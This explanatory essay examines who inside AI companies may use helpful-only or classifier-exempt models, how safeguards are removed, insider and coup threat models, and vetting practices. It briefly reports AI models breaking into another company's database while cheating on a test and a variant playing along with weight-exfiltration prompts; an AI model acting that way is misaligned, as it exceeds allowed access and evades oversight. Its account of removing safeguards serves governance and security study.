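# Who inside an AI company may use models with the safety restrictions removed, and how that access is audited

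## What an unrestricted model is and why companies keep one

An unrestricted model is an AI model with some or all of its safety restrictions removed. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. The versions they sell refuse some requests, such as those for help growing a dangerous virus. The companies also keep internal versions that do not refuse. Staff use these to find out what a malicious person could do with a model and to build the safeguards for the versions customers use.

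Anyone who can use such a version has something the company has decided the public should not have. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical report accompanying the models, that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in the field of chemical and biological weapons. Much of the public detail about these versions comes from Anthropic's own documents, but other companies keep them too. A commenter under *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum essay, notes that the evaluation organisation METR has publicly described its pre-release access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "railfree".

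### How a model comes to refuse

The first stage of training a model, pretraining, teaches it to continue text. The result, called a base model, will continue a passage about nerve agents as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it further, using examples and ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. This second stage includes refusal training, in which the model learns to decline requests in certain areas. Anthropic says in a report under the EU's Digital Services Act that its own approach uses a "constitution" (a written statement of the values the company wants the model to have), human feedback, and classifiers that screen prompts.

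Refusal training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, so any copy of the weights includes the refusals. But people can get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledges that many highly effective jailbreaks are public and work on most current models unless something else blocks them.

AI companies can also restrict the most dangerous subjects with a blocking classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers as they pass and stops those in a forbidden area. Anthropic uses such classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. A classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so if someone switches it off, the model still answers or refuses according to its training.

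Companies also monitor accounts, mostly after the fact. They can review stored traffic with slower, more accurate classifiers because no customer is waiting for a reply. Anthropic wrote in February that it had given offline monitoring less weight in its defences against chemical and biological misuse because it had not found the results actionable enough. It also tracks particular abusers over time, and its *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) assigns designators to the groups it has observed. Such monitoring does not stop the first harmful answer, though it may identify the person who asked for it.

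### Two ways the restrictions come off

One way to remove a model's safety restrictions is to train a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic makes such a variant of each production model it tests by lightly fine-tuning (further training) the model to refuse less often. Anthropic found almost no open refusals in the Claude Opus 4.6 variant, apart from rare, hard-to-reproduce cases involving suicide methods and the handling of model weights. Refusals stayed rare even when the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, told the model to refuse.

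That last finding means that an instruction in the prompt will not reliably restrict what a helpful-only model does, so the company has to put a classifier in front of the model or limit who can reach it.

The change also affects behavior other than refusals. Anthropic found the variant much more lenient when grading other models' cooperation with harmful requests, and significantly more willing to play along with prompts that told it that it had already copied its own weights out of the company. Anthropic saw no clear sign that the variant was deliberately underperforming on tests, and judged the other changes mild. Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fine-tuned to refuse less in classified government work, also went along with some kinds of misuse that Anthropic had not meant to unlock. Fine-tuning is imprecise, so a company that uses it to lift refusals in one subject may also lift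 them in others.

A base model does not refuse reliably either, but it is less of a worry. One participant in the discussion under *Model access for third-parties* recalls that OpenAI gave outsiders access to the base version of GPT-4 quite freely, and that most of them did not care for it because it was much less useful than the finished assistant. He adds that companies do not share helpful-only models freely. This is only a recollection on a forum, but it is consistent with how these models are trained, since the second stage of training makes a helpful-only model useful without making it reluctant to help.

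The other way to remove the restrictions is to leave the model unchanged and take away its blocking classifiers, the programs that sit in front of it. A classifier exemption is a setting that lets a named user or system use the model without them. Anthropic's two releases of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, show how much this setting matters. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the two have identical weights. Fable 5 ships with broader classifier coverage, and Mythos 5 is available by invitation only.

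Someone with an exemption from the classifier is still using a model trained to refuse harmful requests, so it will probably refuse a blunt request for a weapon. But that refusal is now the only barrier, and public jailbreaks defeat it. A company can run a helpful-only model behind a working classifier, exempt an ordinary model from the classifier, or remove both restrictions at once.

A helpful-only model and an exemption need different controls. A helpful-only model is a separate set of weights, so the company has to know where the copies are, which accounts can call them and when someone will delete them. An exemption is a line in a configuration that can apply to one person, an access key or a whole platform, and extending it takes no training or computing power. The company has to control who can set the exemption flag and have a procedure for finding where it is set. The Next Web's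 *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag Anthropic meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. If an outsider steals an exempt customer's key, the company can cancel it, and Anthropic pays vendors to search for leaked keys, but no one can cancel stolen weights.

Staff access is separate from programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, through which outside organisations apply to use a model with looser safeguards.

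### What companies use them for

Companies keep an unrestricted model mainly to measure what their models can do. If an ordinary model refuses a tester's request to plan an attack, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have planned one. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The company built a simulated social media environment with moderators and opponents, and set two tasks. The first was to discourage one candidate's supporters from voting, and the second was to inflame divisions within a country. Each task had 70 success criteria. The unrestricted, or "helpful-only", version met 59.5% of them in the first task and 42.1% in the second. The fully trained version scored near 0% because it generally refused at the start.

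If Anthropic had tested only the second version, it would have measured a score near zero for a model that can do about half the work. The higher scores do not show that the model can produce propaganda autonomously, since Anthropic judged that it still needed substantial human direction for most steps. The helpful-only version of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached 54.4% on the voting task. Each new model needs its own helpful-only version for such testing. Anthropic used one of Claude Opus 5 for an updated form of the same test in July 2026, and one of Mythos 5.1 in September.

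Some tests take longer because they involve human participants, as in the virology trial in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours each to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve participants who used the helpful-only Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten who used Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for ten who used Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable. No participant produced a complete protocol.

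These groups are small. Users of the older Opus 4.5 did better than users of its successor, which suggests the results are noisy, though the Opus 4.5 users could also spread their hours over four days while the others had three. The comparison with the control group is firmer, since Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview users wrote significantly better protocols than the six people who had only the internet. Even with a perfect protocol, someone would still have to do the laboratory work, which is hard for experts.

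Companies use results like these to help decide which safeguards a model needs. In an earlier trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, while those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.7. Anthropic had set 2.8 as its threshold for stronger safeguards. It applied them to Opus 4 anyway because, on the evidence as a whole, it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. Sonnet 4 kept the lighter safeguards.

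Jailbreaking the ordinary model whenever a company needs a measurement may not be an adequate substitute for keeping an unrestricted one, because Anthropic's limited testing suggests that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse. A test run through such a jailbreak would understate what a thief with the weights, or a user with an exceptionally good jailbreak, might get from the model. For its automated biology tests on Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran several snapshots of the model, including the helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

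Red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker, raises the same problem over longer conversations. More than a dozen specialists questioned Mythos Preview about every stage of a biological or chemical attack, from the first idea to dissemination, and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Because this work and the virology trial take so long, Anthropic ran both on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, and used automated tests to argue that the released model was no more capable in the ways that mattered. The people doing this work therefore need access to the unrestricted version for days at a stretch, while the company is still finishing the model it will release.

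The remaining uses involve building safeguards. A blocking classifier learns from examples of what it should block, which an ordinary model will not write. Anthropic says it uses its reduced-refusal variants to produce this training data. It also uses them to simulate users in automated audits of other models when the user must show knowledge of a dangerous field. The company says it does not generally use these variants in Claude Code, its programming tool, or for everyday advice. If so, far fewer staff should need one at any given moment than use Claude.

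### Levels of access and some terms

Access to a model can mean running it (inference), fine-tuning it, or having the weights themselves. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies tell regulators roughly how many people have each type of access, and that they separately count the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters.

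Inference access lets a person send requests to the model and get answers. The model stays on the company's machines, where the company can log the exchange, limit its volume or cut it off. Fine-tuning access lets a person train the model further. Anthropic makes its reduced-refusal variants by light fine-tuning, so someone with this access could turn a restricted model into an unrestricted one if no other safeguard prevented it. A person who holds the weights can run the model elsewhere, with no classifier or log, and the company cannot withdraw it. Anthropic says its security would make stealing the weights difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. The following sections cover inference access, and discuss fine-tuning and weights where they are relevant to it.

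An unreleased model may still have safety restrictions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it, and treats the safeguards on that system as a separate question. Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it publicly, but we cannot tell from that date alone which employees could use the helpful-only version. Privileged access is permission to use a model or system in ways that ordinary staff and customers cannot. An insider is anyone with authorised access, whether employee or contractor, who may misuse it deliberately, under pressure or by mistake.

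A few more terms come from computer security, and the case of a researcher who needs a helpful-only model for a three-day trial can illustrate them. Least privilege means that she gets only the access the trial requires, for only as long as the trial requires it. Standing access stays open until someone removes it, so she could still have it a year later. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve or carry out an action that neither can do alone, such as giving her access to the model. An audit log is the company's record of who did what and when, kept so that someone else can check it. Recertification is a periodic check at which she must justify her access again or lose it.

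## What a person with this access could do

A person who can query an unrestricted model can get help with things they lack the skill, time or accomplices to do alone. How much this matters depends on what they could already do. Delaney and colleagues divide the harm an insider could do with an internal model into misuse, theft of the weights, and sabotage of the company's research, for example by poisoning the data that trains its next model. Someone who can only send requests to an unrestricted model is mainly a misuse risk. To steal weights or sabotage research, they would also need access to the company's storage or training code, though the model could then help them avoid detection.

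### What the model adds for different people

An employee acting alone, out of a grievance or an ideology, might want to release a virus. Many technical staff at an AI company are programmers, who probably know little virology. A helpful-only model can supply much of that knowledge but not laboratory skill, and nobody in Anthropic's virology trial produced a complete protocol, even on paper.

Unlike a biological attack, a cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's own tests found that Mythos 5 was a meaningful leap in offensive hacking, and Anthropic kept it from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. Transformer's news article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI models without guardrails, without being told to, broke into a database at another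 company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. An employee who wanted to break into a system would start with that capability and could add inside knowledge. For now, a lone employee therefore looks more dangerous in hacking than in biology, unless that employee is a biology specialist. Companies give unrestricted models to biologists because testing them on biology takes a biologist, so some users already have the laboratory skills that the model can't provide.

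A foreign intelligence service that recruits or threatens an employee can supply laboratories, experts and money. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 without safeguards was about this kind of well-resourced attacker. The employee only has to type in the questions and pass on the answers, and doesn't need to understand the subject. Delaney and colleagues think foreign agents would be hard to catch even with world-class personnel security. They want companies to disclose whether staff learn to recognise coercion and have a confidential way to report it. The reporting channel seems especially useful because an employee under threat may be unwilling to help and looking for a way out.

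An outsider who steals an employee's account can get the same answers without recruiting anyone. Anthropic has described suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors who persistently test its public safeguards. With the right employee's login, they could avoid those safeguards, and the log would attribute their requests to someone who had done nothing. Delaney and colleagues leave out outsiders who aren't working with an insider, because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. That is reasonable for weights but not for logins, since a red-teamer's password may give a thief access to a model that answers dangerous requests, which a customer's password usually doesn't.

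An unrestricted model makes ordinary mistakes more serious, even when the user means no harm. A researcher might leave an access key in shared code, paste a hazardous protocol into a document that hundreds of colleagues can open, or connect the model to the internet in a badly isolated test. The mistake may also be the company's. A wrong setting let contractors, roughly 50,000 of them according to The Next Web, use Anthropic's models without the bioweapon classifiers.

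Senior leaders already control money, staff and computing power, but they can't easily get hundreds of people to work secretly on something illegal, because some would refuse and others would talk. The more of that work an unrestricted model can do, the fewer people a leader has to persuade. Leaders may also be able to change the rules that bind everyone else.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues offer a way to assess these threats, which they credit to forthcoming work by METR. To cause harm, an insider needs means, motive and opportunity. Means are the person's own skills and resources plus any help from the model. Motive is the inclination to cause harm. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the company's access controls and monitoring. A company can argue that its internal use of a model is safe by giving evidence that at least one of these is missing,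 preferably with evidence on all three in case one argument fails.

As evidence about a person's means to cause harm, the company would report trials comparing people who use the internal model with people who use public ones, and the model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. It would also report whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. A helpful-only model is designed not to refuse, so the company has to rely on the trials and test scores.

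The company would address motive by describing its background checks and reporting how many people it had flagged as possible risks, along with any breaches of security rules, malicious or not. It would address opportunity by describing the logs and limits on use and saying how many people have access. It would also report the results of tests in which security specialists play an insider backed by a foreign intelligence service.

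Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on means to weaken as models improve. A company that argued in 2024 that its model could not help much with an attack may be unable to say so two years later. Evidence about motive is also weak, because a check at hiring can't show what an employee will want after a dismissal warning or a threat to their family. Companies have the most direct control over opportunity, but their controls often have gaps that no one notices until someone tests them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Anthropic's offline monitoring does not cover all employees, or all usage on sensitive computer clusters.

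The framework fits deliberate wrongdoing by ordinary staff best. A careless user causes harm without a motive, so vetting for loyalty won't prevent it. A chief executive's opportunity is hard to assess because they may be able to order an exception to the controls the company relies on.

### The comparison with public models

Delaney and colleagues ask a company to show that its internal use of AI doesn't meaningfully increase risk beyond what public AI systems and other tools already create. Their proposed reports would always cover a helpful-only model that has fewer safeguards than anything the company has released.

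Suppose anyone could download a model with no working safeguards that was nearly as good at planning a cyberattack as the company's internal one. Strict control of the internal model would then slow down safety research while preventing very little, since a malicious employee could use the public model instead. But if the internal model could plan attacks that no public system could, an account on it would be worth stealing, and the company could justify considerable inconvenience to protect it.

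The size of this lead varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release. METR had GPT-5 for three weeks before release, though OpenAI's staff may have used it for longer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company intends to keep this model for internal use only. It was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. The lead was larger on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, at 62.8% against 50.3%. Neither figure measures help with weapons or hacking. To apply the marginal-risk standard, a company needs to measure the gap in the dangerous field itself, because the gap on a general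 index may be much smaller or larger.

Even when two models share the same weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, a user who is exempt from the classifiers can get answers that an ordinary customer can't. So besides comparing the models' capabilities, we should compare what an insider can get with what the public can get in practice, including through jailbreaks. The better a company protects its public model, the more an exemption gives an insider that the public can't get. A company that improves its public classifiers should therefore also review who is exempt from them.

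The standard has weaknesses even when a company measures it properly. If every company compares its internal model with the latest public releases, each can find a small difference while the absolute danger grows with every release. thezvi likes that Anthropic assesses absolute risk as well as marginal risk, and reporting both helps with this problem. The comparison is also much less informative about sabotage and theft, since no public model gives its users a way into the company's training code. Delaney and colleagues don't say how large a difference must be to be meaningful, which leaves the company much room to judge in its own favour.

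### When only a few people have access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the case for worrying about leaders. It argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. One route it describes is exclusive access, in which a few people can use powerful AI capabilities that nobody else has.

The argument begins with a prediction that AI will surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and that a leading company will be able to run millions of copies. If everyone had such systems, different groups could keep each other in check, but the argument's second prediction is that access will narrow. Training costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research could let the leader pull away, and governments might merge the remaining projects. The companies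 left at the front would probably not release their most dangerous capabilities to the public.

According to an April 2025 paper, AI company employees could use helpful-only models at the time. The paper predicts that companies will restrict this access as the models become more dangerous, and that few human researchers will need it once AI systems do the research. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and staff would struggle to stop them. Company leaders might also be able to hide how capable their systems were.

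Someone with this access could use the models' superior hacking ability to take over autonomous weapons that the military had already deployed. A company leader who controlled automated research and factories could build new weapons in secret. A head of state might not need weapons, and could use the models to plan legal and political moves against courts and opponents until no effective check on their power remained.

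In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why a plotter might not need overwhelming force. He draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to make the coup look as if it has already succeeded. They seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest can't tell what their colleagues think. Afterwards the new rulers still need people to run the country. Davidson mentions that Ghana's military once handed power back because of widespread dissatisfaction, and says sufficiently powerful AI might have let it replace the people who would not cooperate.

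Much of this depends on technology that did not exist when the paper was written, as it acknowledges. The route through hacked weapons also requires a military that has widely deployed fully autonomous weapons. An executive with a helpful-only model in 2026 may have excellent help with hacking, but hacking is only one part of the scenario. The paper also acknowledges that it is unclear how far AI will exceed people at political strategy, and that the risk is significantly higher if one project leads than if several are roughly level. Davidson told AXRP that established democracies have been robust against military coups. He is less confident that they could resist elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on themselves, and cites Hungary and Venezuela.

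Another objection is that a leader determined to seize power would remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts that this could happen with many of them, but replies that some leaders would take power only if they had an easy opportunity, so safeguards that prevent the opportunity may be enough. It adds that other safeguards, such as terms in a contract with a government, can't be changed without another party's agreement. This reply is persuasive about opportunists but much less so about a leader who has planned ahead.

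The risk of a coup complicates access policy even if a coup is unlikely. A company worried about a lone employee will want as few people as possible to use the unrestricted model. But then fewer colleagues know what the model can do, or would notice a leader misusing it. Forethought regards access by a single actor as the worst case, and recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, such as auditors. Where that is too risky, it recommends that those parties at least be able to monitor the use. A company could do this by letting a small group use the model and a larger, independent group read the logs.

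### Whether to train a helpful-only model at all

Forethought also suggests that companies could avoid training guardrail-free models, because if a developer relies on a model's values to prevent misuse, a version without those values is a security hole. A developer that taught the values early enough in training might never need to create such a version.

Davidson finds it plausible that companies could train models that are very useful internally without being helpful-only. For evaluations, they could fine-tune a model case by case and delete the weights afterwards.

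Under a complete ban, testers would have to rely on models that refuse or on jailbreaks that weaken the answers, and the company would lose its source of harmful examples for training classifiers. Davidson's version avoids most of these problems, but the company would have to make a new variant for each round of testing and keep it until the work ended, which could take weeks for a trial with human participants. After the company deleted the weights, nobody could repeat a disputed test on exactly the same model. These drawbacks look modest, given that Anthropic already makes its variants by light fine-tuning.

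But an insider can still make a helpful-only model at a company that doesn't keep one permanently. Forethought points out that technical staff often fine-tune models in their research, and that any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks its original rules. Training AI systems to refuse to help remove guardrails would also obstruct honest work, because an evaluator's request may look the same as a thief's. If there is officially no unrestricted model, anyone who secretly makes one may have exclusive access to it, which is what Forethought fears. A company that adopts Davidson's proposal therefore has to control who can fine-tune its models and check that people delete the variants they make.

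### How often trusted staff misuse access

There seem to be no public figures on how often AI company staff misuse unrestricted models. The nearest evidence comes from other organisations that give employees sensitive access.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects phone calls and electronic messages. In September 2013 its inspector general, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that there had been 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since the start of 2003. Several involved employees who spied on partners or former partners. One member of the military looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. Another employee listened to the calls of foreign women between 1998 and 2003. He came under investigation after a woman he was seeing suspected that he was listening to her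 calls.

Twelve cases in a decade is a small number for a large agency, but the letter counted only deliberate misuse that someone discovered and the inspector general could confirm. An internal NSA audit that *The Washington Post* published in August 2013 found 2,776 incidents in one year in which the agency broke its privacy rules or exceeded its authority. Most were unintended. The two counts measure different things, but they suggest that mistakes are far more common than deliberate misuse.

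In August 2021 the news site Motherboard reported, citing an internal document, that Google had dismissed 18 people over security issues in 2018, 26 in 2019 and 36 in 2020. These totals cover more than snooping on users. In 2020, 86% of the allegations concerned mishandling of confidential information, such as passing it to outsiders, and 10% concerned misuse of systems, which could include looking at user data without permission. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 135,000 employees at the end of 2020, so the 36 dismissals that year come to roughly one employee in 3,800.

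Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, used the access he had for his job to steal trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024 over more than 500 files, and a later indictment counted more than 1,000. According to prosecutors, he began in May 2022 by copying material into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files, and uploading those to a personal account. This got past Google's detection at the time, and the company did not discover these uploads until December 2023 or later. Meanwhile he was working with technology companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He did not take model weights, but his case closely resembles the threat from an employee with outside ties.

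If Google's rate applied to unrestricted models, the company would expect about one dismissal every 38 years in a group of 100 users, and about 13 a year among 50,000 contractors. The rate may not apply to these models, so the figures mainly illustrate how much the size of the group matters.

Many people might be tempted to spy on someone they are jealous of, but few want a plan for a biological weapon, so deliberate misuse should be rarer with an unrestricted model than with a surveillance system. But the harm from one case could be far greater than the harm from reading an ex-girlfriend's email, so a low rate shouldn't reassure a company much. NSA staff with access to surveillance systems also hold security clearances and take polygraph tests, whereas Anthropic's contractors were vetted by outside vendors, many with weak screening. An organisation that reviews its logs more closely will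 also find more cases and appear to have worse staff. We can learn almost nothing from these figures about senior leaders, who are few and often have authority over the people who would investigate them.

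## Choosing who gets access

Every additional user of an unrestricted model adds a little risk, even if almost all users are trustworthy. A company can limit the number of users by first identifying the tasks that can't be done with an ordinary model. It then has to find suitable people for those tasks, vet them, and give someone the authority to refuse them access.

### Which jobs need an unrestricted model

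Stix and colleagues describe three groups that might get access to a company's internal model. The first is the whole company, possibly including contractors. The second is selected teams or projects, whose members the company picks for their expertise, seniority or security clearance. The third is a few individuals, or in the narrowest case only the chief executive. Accountability weakens as the group gets smaller.

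Company-wide access to an unreleased model that still refuses dangerous requests may be sensible, since programmers throughout the company can use it in their work. Such broad access is hard to justify for a helpful-only model, which has the safety restrictions removed, because a programmer or a sales manager almost never needs an answer that the ordinary model would refuse.

The people who need a helpful-only model are mostly capability testers, red-teamers, classifier engineers and some of the researchers who audit other models. The staff who train the helpful-only model and check that it works also need access.

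Even on these teams, many people need only the model's output, not access to the model itself. An engineer who runs an automated biology test needs the score, so the company can give the testing system an account that can run only that test. A classifier engineer needs examples of harmful text, which two or three colleagues could generate for the whole team. The company would have to protect the stored examples, since some may be as dangerous as live answers. But an attacker who had only those examples couldn't ask follow-up questions, and being able to ask them is much of what makes a model useful to an attacker.

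Executives need the test results, but it is hard to think of a test that only a chief executive could run. If the chief executive wants to see what the model can do before deciding on its release, a tester can demonstrate it. If access depended on a person's tasks, the most senior people would usually have none. That would also prevent the exclusive access Forethought worries about, provided executives couldn't change the rule themselves.

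A list of eligible jobs won't stop other staff from reaching a less restricted model by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, says the company is building controls to prevent this for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Stix and colleagues want access policies to name both the people and the AI systems that may use an internal model, since AI systems may eventually be its main users.

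### Opening one subject at a time

Someone who tests whether a model can break into computer networks doesn't need its help with biological viruses. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a way to give customers access to each subject separately. Experts would sort the sensitive topics in a field by risk, and the company would set a check for each category. In an example from pathogen biology, anyone could ask about the basics. A user would have to prove their identity to see protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and would need a biosafety certificate to ask about the surface proteins of viruses. A classifier would identify each answer's category, and the system would then check whether the user was allowed to see it.

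A company could adapt this for staff by running a helpful-only model behind classifiers for every sensitive field except the tester's own. A thief who stole a network tester's password would then get little help with biology. But the company would need a good classifier for each field, and Wybitul acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the proposed methods for sorting answers by risk. Some harmful knowledge may also be made up entirely of pieces that harmless work requires. The inconvenience to staff seems tolerable, since Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and a company already knows who its employees are.

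A certificate mainly proves competence. The best-qualified biology tester may also be the insider who could do the most harm with the model's answers, so the company has to vet her for more than her qualifications.

### Who asks, who checks and who decides

AI companies could handle access requests the way US special access programs do. These programs protect military secrets with tighter rules than those for an ordinary top-secret clearance. A sponsor nominates a person and explains what they would contribute. A security officer checks whether the person is eligible, and a different official decides whether to grant access. Some programs also limit the number of positions, so a newcomer can join only when one is free.

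When a researcher needs a helpful-only model for a three-day trial, her manager is the natural sponsor because the manager knows the work. The request would state the task, the subject and the end date. It should also explain why an ordinary model isn't enough, or why a colleague who already has access can't run the trial for her. A manager who wants access for a whole team would have to make this case for each person.

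The security team would vet anyone requesting access. It should be able to block a request but not approve one alone, because it can judge whether the person is a risk but not whether the proposed trial is worth running. A manager should not approve a request he has sponsored, because he could easily let a deadline outweigh a security concern.

Stix and colleagues propose two bodies for the larger decisions. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each new model before internal use and implement the access restrictions. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the team's report and decide whether the company could use the model internally. If it approved, it would write the policy on who could use the model and for what. For example, security researchers with clearances might get full access, while product and sales staff might get little or none.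 Users would need training first, and the rules would get stricter as models became more capable.

Such a board could hardly consider every three-day trial. It could decide which jobs are eligible and set a maximum number of users, then leave the choice of individuals to a smaller panel. The maximum has a precedent in chemical regulation, which Stix and colleagues draw on. A US manufacturer that wants to test the market for a new chemical before completing the usual notification must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum number of people who may receive it. A cap forces managers to compare requests. Without one, a company can approve fifty individually reasonable requests and end up with a group that nobody would have chosen.

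They would prefer independent experts on the board, because employees have a conflict of interest when refusing access would delay their own company's work. But they acknowledge that an outside board's power depends on its legal position, since someone else may be able to overrule or dissolve it. For models that matter to national security, they suggest that government officials could fill the board and require users to have security clearances.

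Candidates should be able to refuse access. Access makes them targets for criminals and foreign intelligence services, and red-teaming can mean reading disturbing material for weeks. If refusing would damage their careers, some will accept reluctantly. Candidates the company turns down should be able to appeal, because vetting files contain mistakes.

### What the companies disclose

Companies have published more about their general approach to access than about who has it. In the summary of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists manual vetting of users with classifier exemptions among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It expects its controls on exemptions to evolve. These protections apply to models it has released, so the vetting may mostly concern customers.

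OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure that its policies determine who may approve an access request, and that more than one person must approve entry to an environment containing model weights. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also restricted knowledge of sensitive projects. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the work in shared offices only with colleagues it had admitted to the project. This resembles granting access by named team, but it concerns trade secrets and weights, and we can infer little from it about who can query a helpful-only model.

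In a 2025 paper that Stix and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind researchers recommended limiting access to dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted purposes. We can't tell from this recommendation which Google employees qualify.

The Next Web reported the largest published headcount, roughly 50,000 vendor-vetted contractors, but that figure comes from a failure. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators headcounts, among other measures against insider threats, and say their recommendations go beyond what the industry did in April 2026. This suggests Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not then routinely reporting how many employees had been deliberately given access.

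Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some of this private. A spy could use a detailed account of the vetting to prepare for it, so Delaney and colleagues would put that account in a confidential annex. The case for withholding the number of users is much weaker. Knowing that a company has 40 users rather than 400 would help an attacker very little, but the public would learn a lot from it about the company's standards.

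### What vetting tests

An identity check establishes that an applicant is who they claim to be. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains staff in computer security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews, and his background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person. The company caught him when the laptop it had sent him began loading malicious software. Meeting new users in person and checking their documents would make this trick much harder.

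A check of someone's record covers criminal convictions, previous employers and past breaches of security rules. The breaches may be the most useful part of the record when deciding who can use an unrestricted model. Mistakes are probably much more common than deliberate misuse, and a person who keeps leaving access keys in shared code will probably do it again.

Financial checks can reveal debts that might make a bribe tempting, and wealth that a salary can't explain. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. A serious look at his finances could have exposed him years earlier. Financial checks would not have caught Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba out of political conviction and took almost no money.

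Vetting for foreign pressure covers relatives abroad, business interests and contacts with foreign officials. A loyal employee may still give in if a foreign government threatens to arrest a parent. Threats can also come from people nearby. In December 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland held the families of two Northern Bank employees hostage and forced the employees to help them take £26.5 million. No background check could have predicted this, because nothing about the employees suggested it would happen.

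Finally, people's conduct can change after they are hired. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, about three years before he began copying its trade secrets, so a thorough check at hiring might have found nothing. Later checks could look for an undisclosed second job, unexplained foreign travel or a bitter dispute with a manager. Repeated checks are more intrusive than a single one because the company has to keep watching people who have done nothing wrong.

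### The nuclear and pathogen programmes

The US armed forces have run a Personnel Reliability Program since the 1960s for people who work with nuclear weapons. It is based on the idea that trust can lapse. A certifying official in the person's own unit reviews their background investigation, personnel file and medical history, and interviews them. The most sensitive jobs, which combine access with technical knowledge, require a deeper investigation than jobs such as guarding a site.

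Certified people remain under observation. They must report their own problems, such as a new prescription that might affect their judgement, and supervisors and colleagues must report worrying behaviour. The certifying official can suspend someone for a few days without treating it as a punishment, or remove them from the work. The grounds include carelessness, illness and drinking as well as disloyalty. The political scientist Scott Sagan has cited figures showing that the military removed roughly 2.5% to 5% of certified people in a year. At 4%, a group of 200 would lose eight people a year.

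Observation by colleagues works only if they are willing to report each other. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that about 90 nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating, which it discovered through an unrelated drug investigation. The officers were certified, had a duty to report and understood the stakes of their jobs, but the cheating still spread through a large part of the force at the base.

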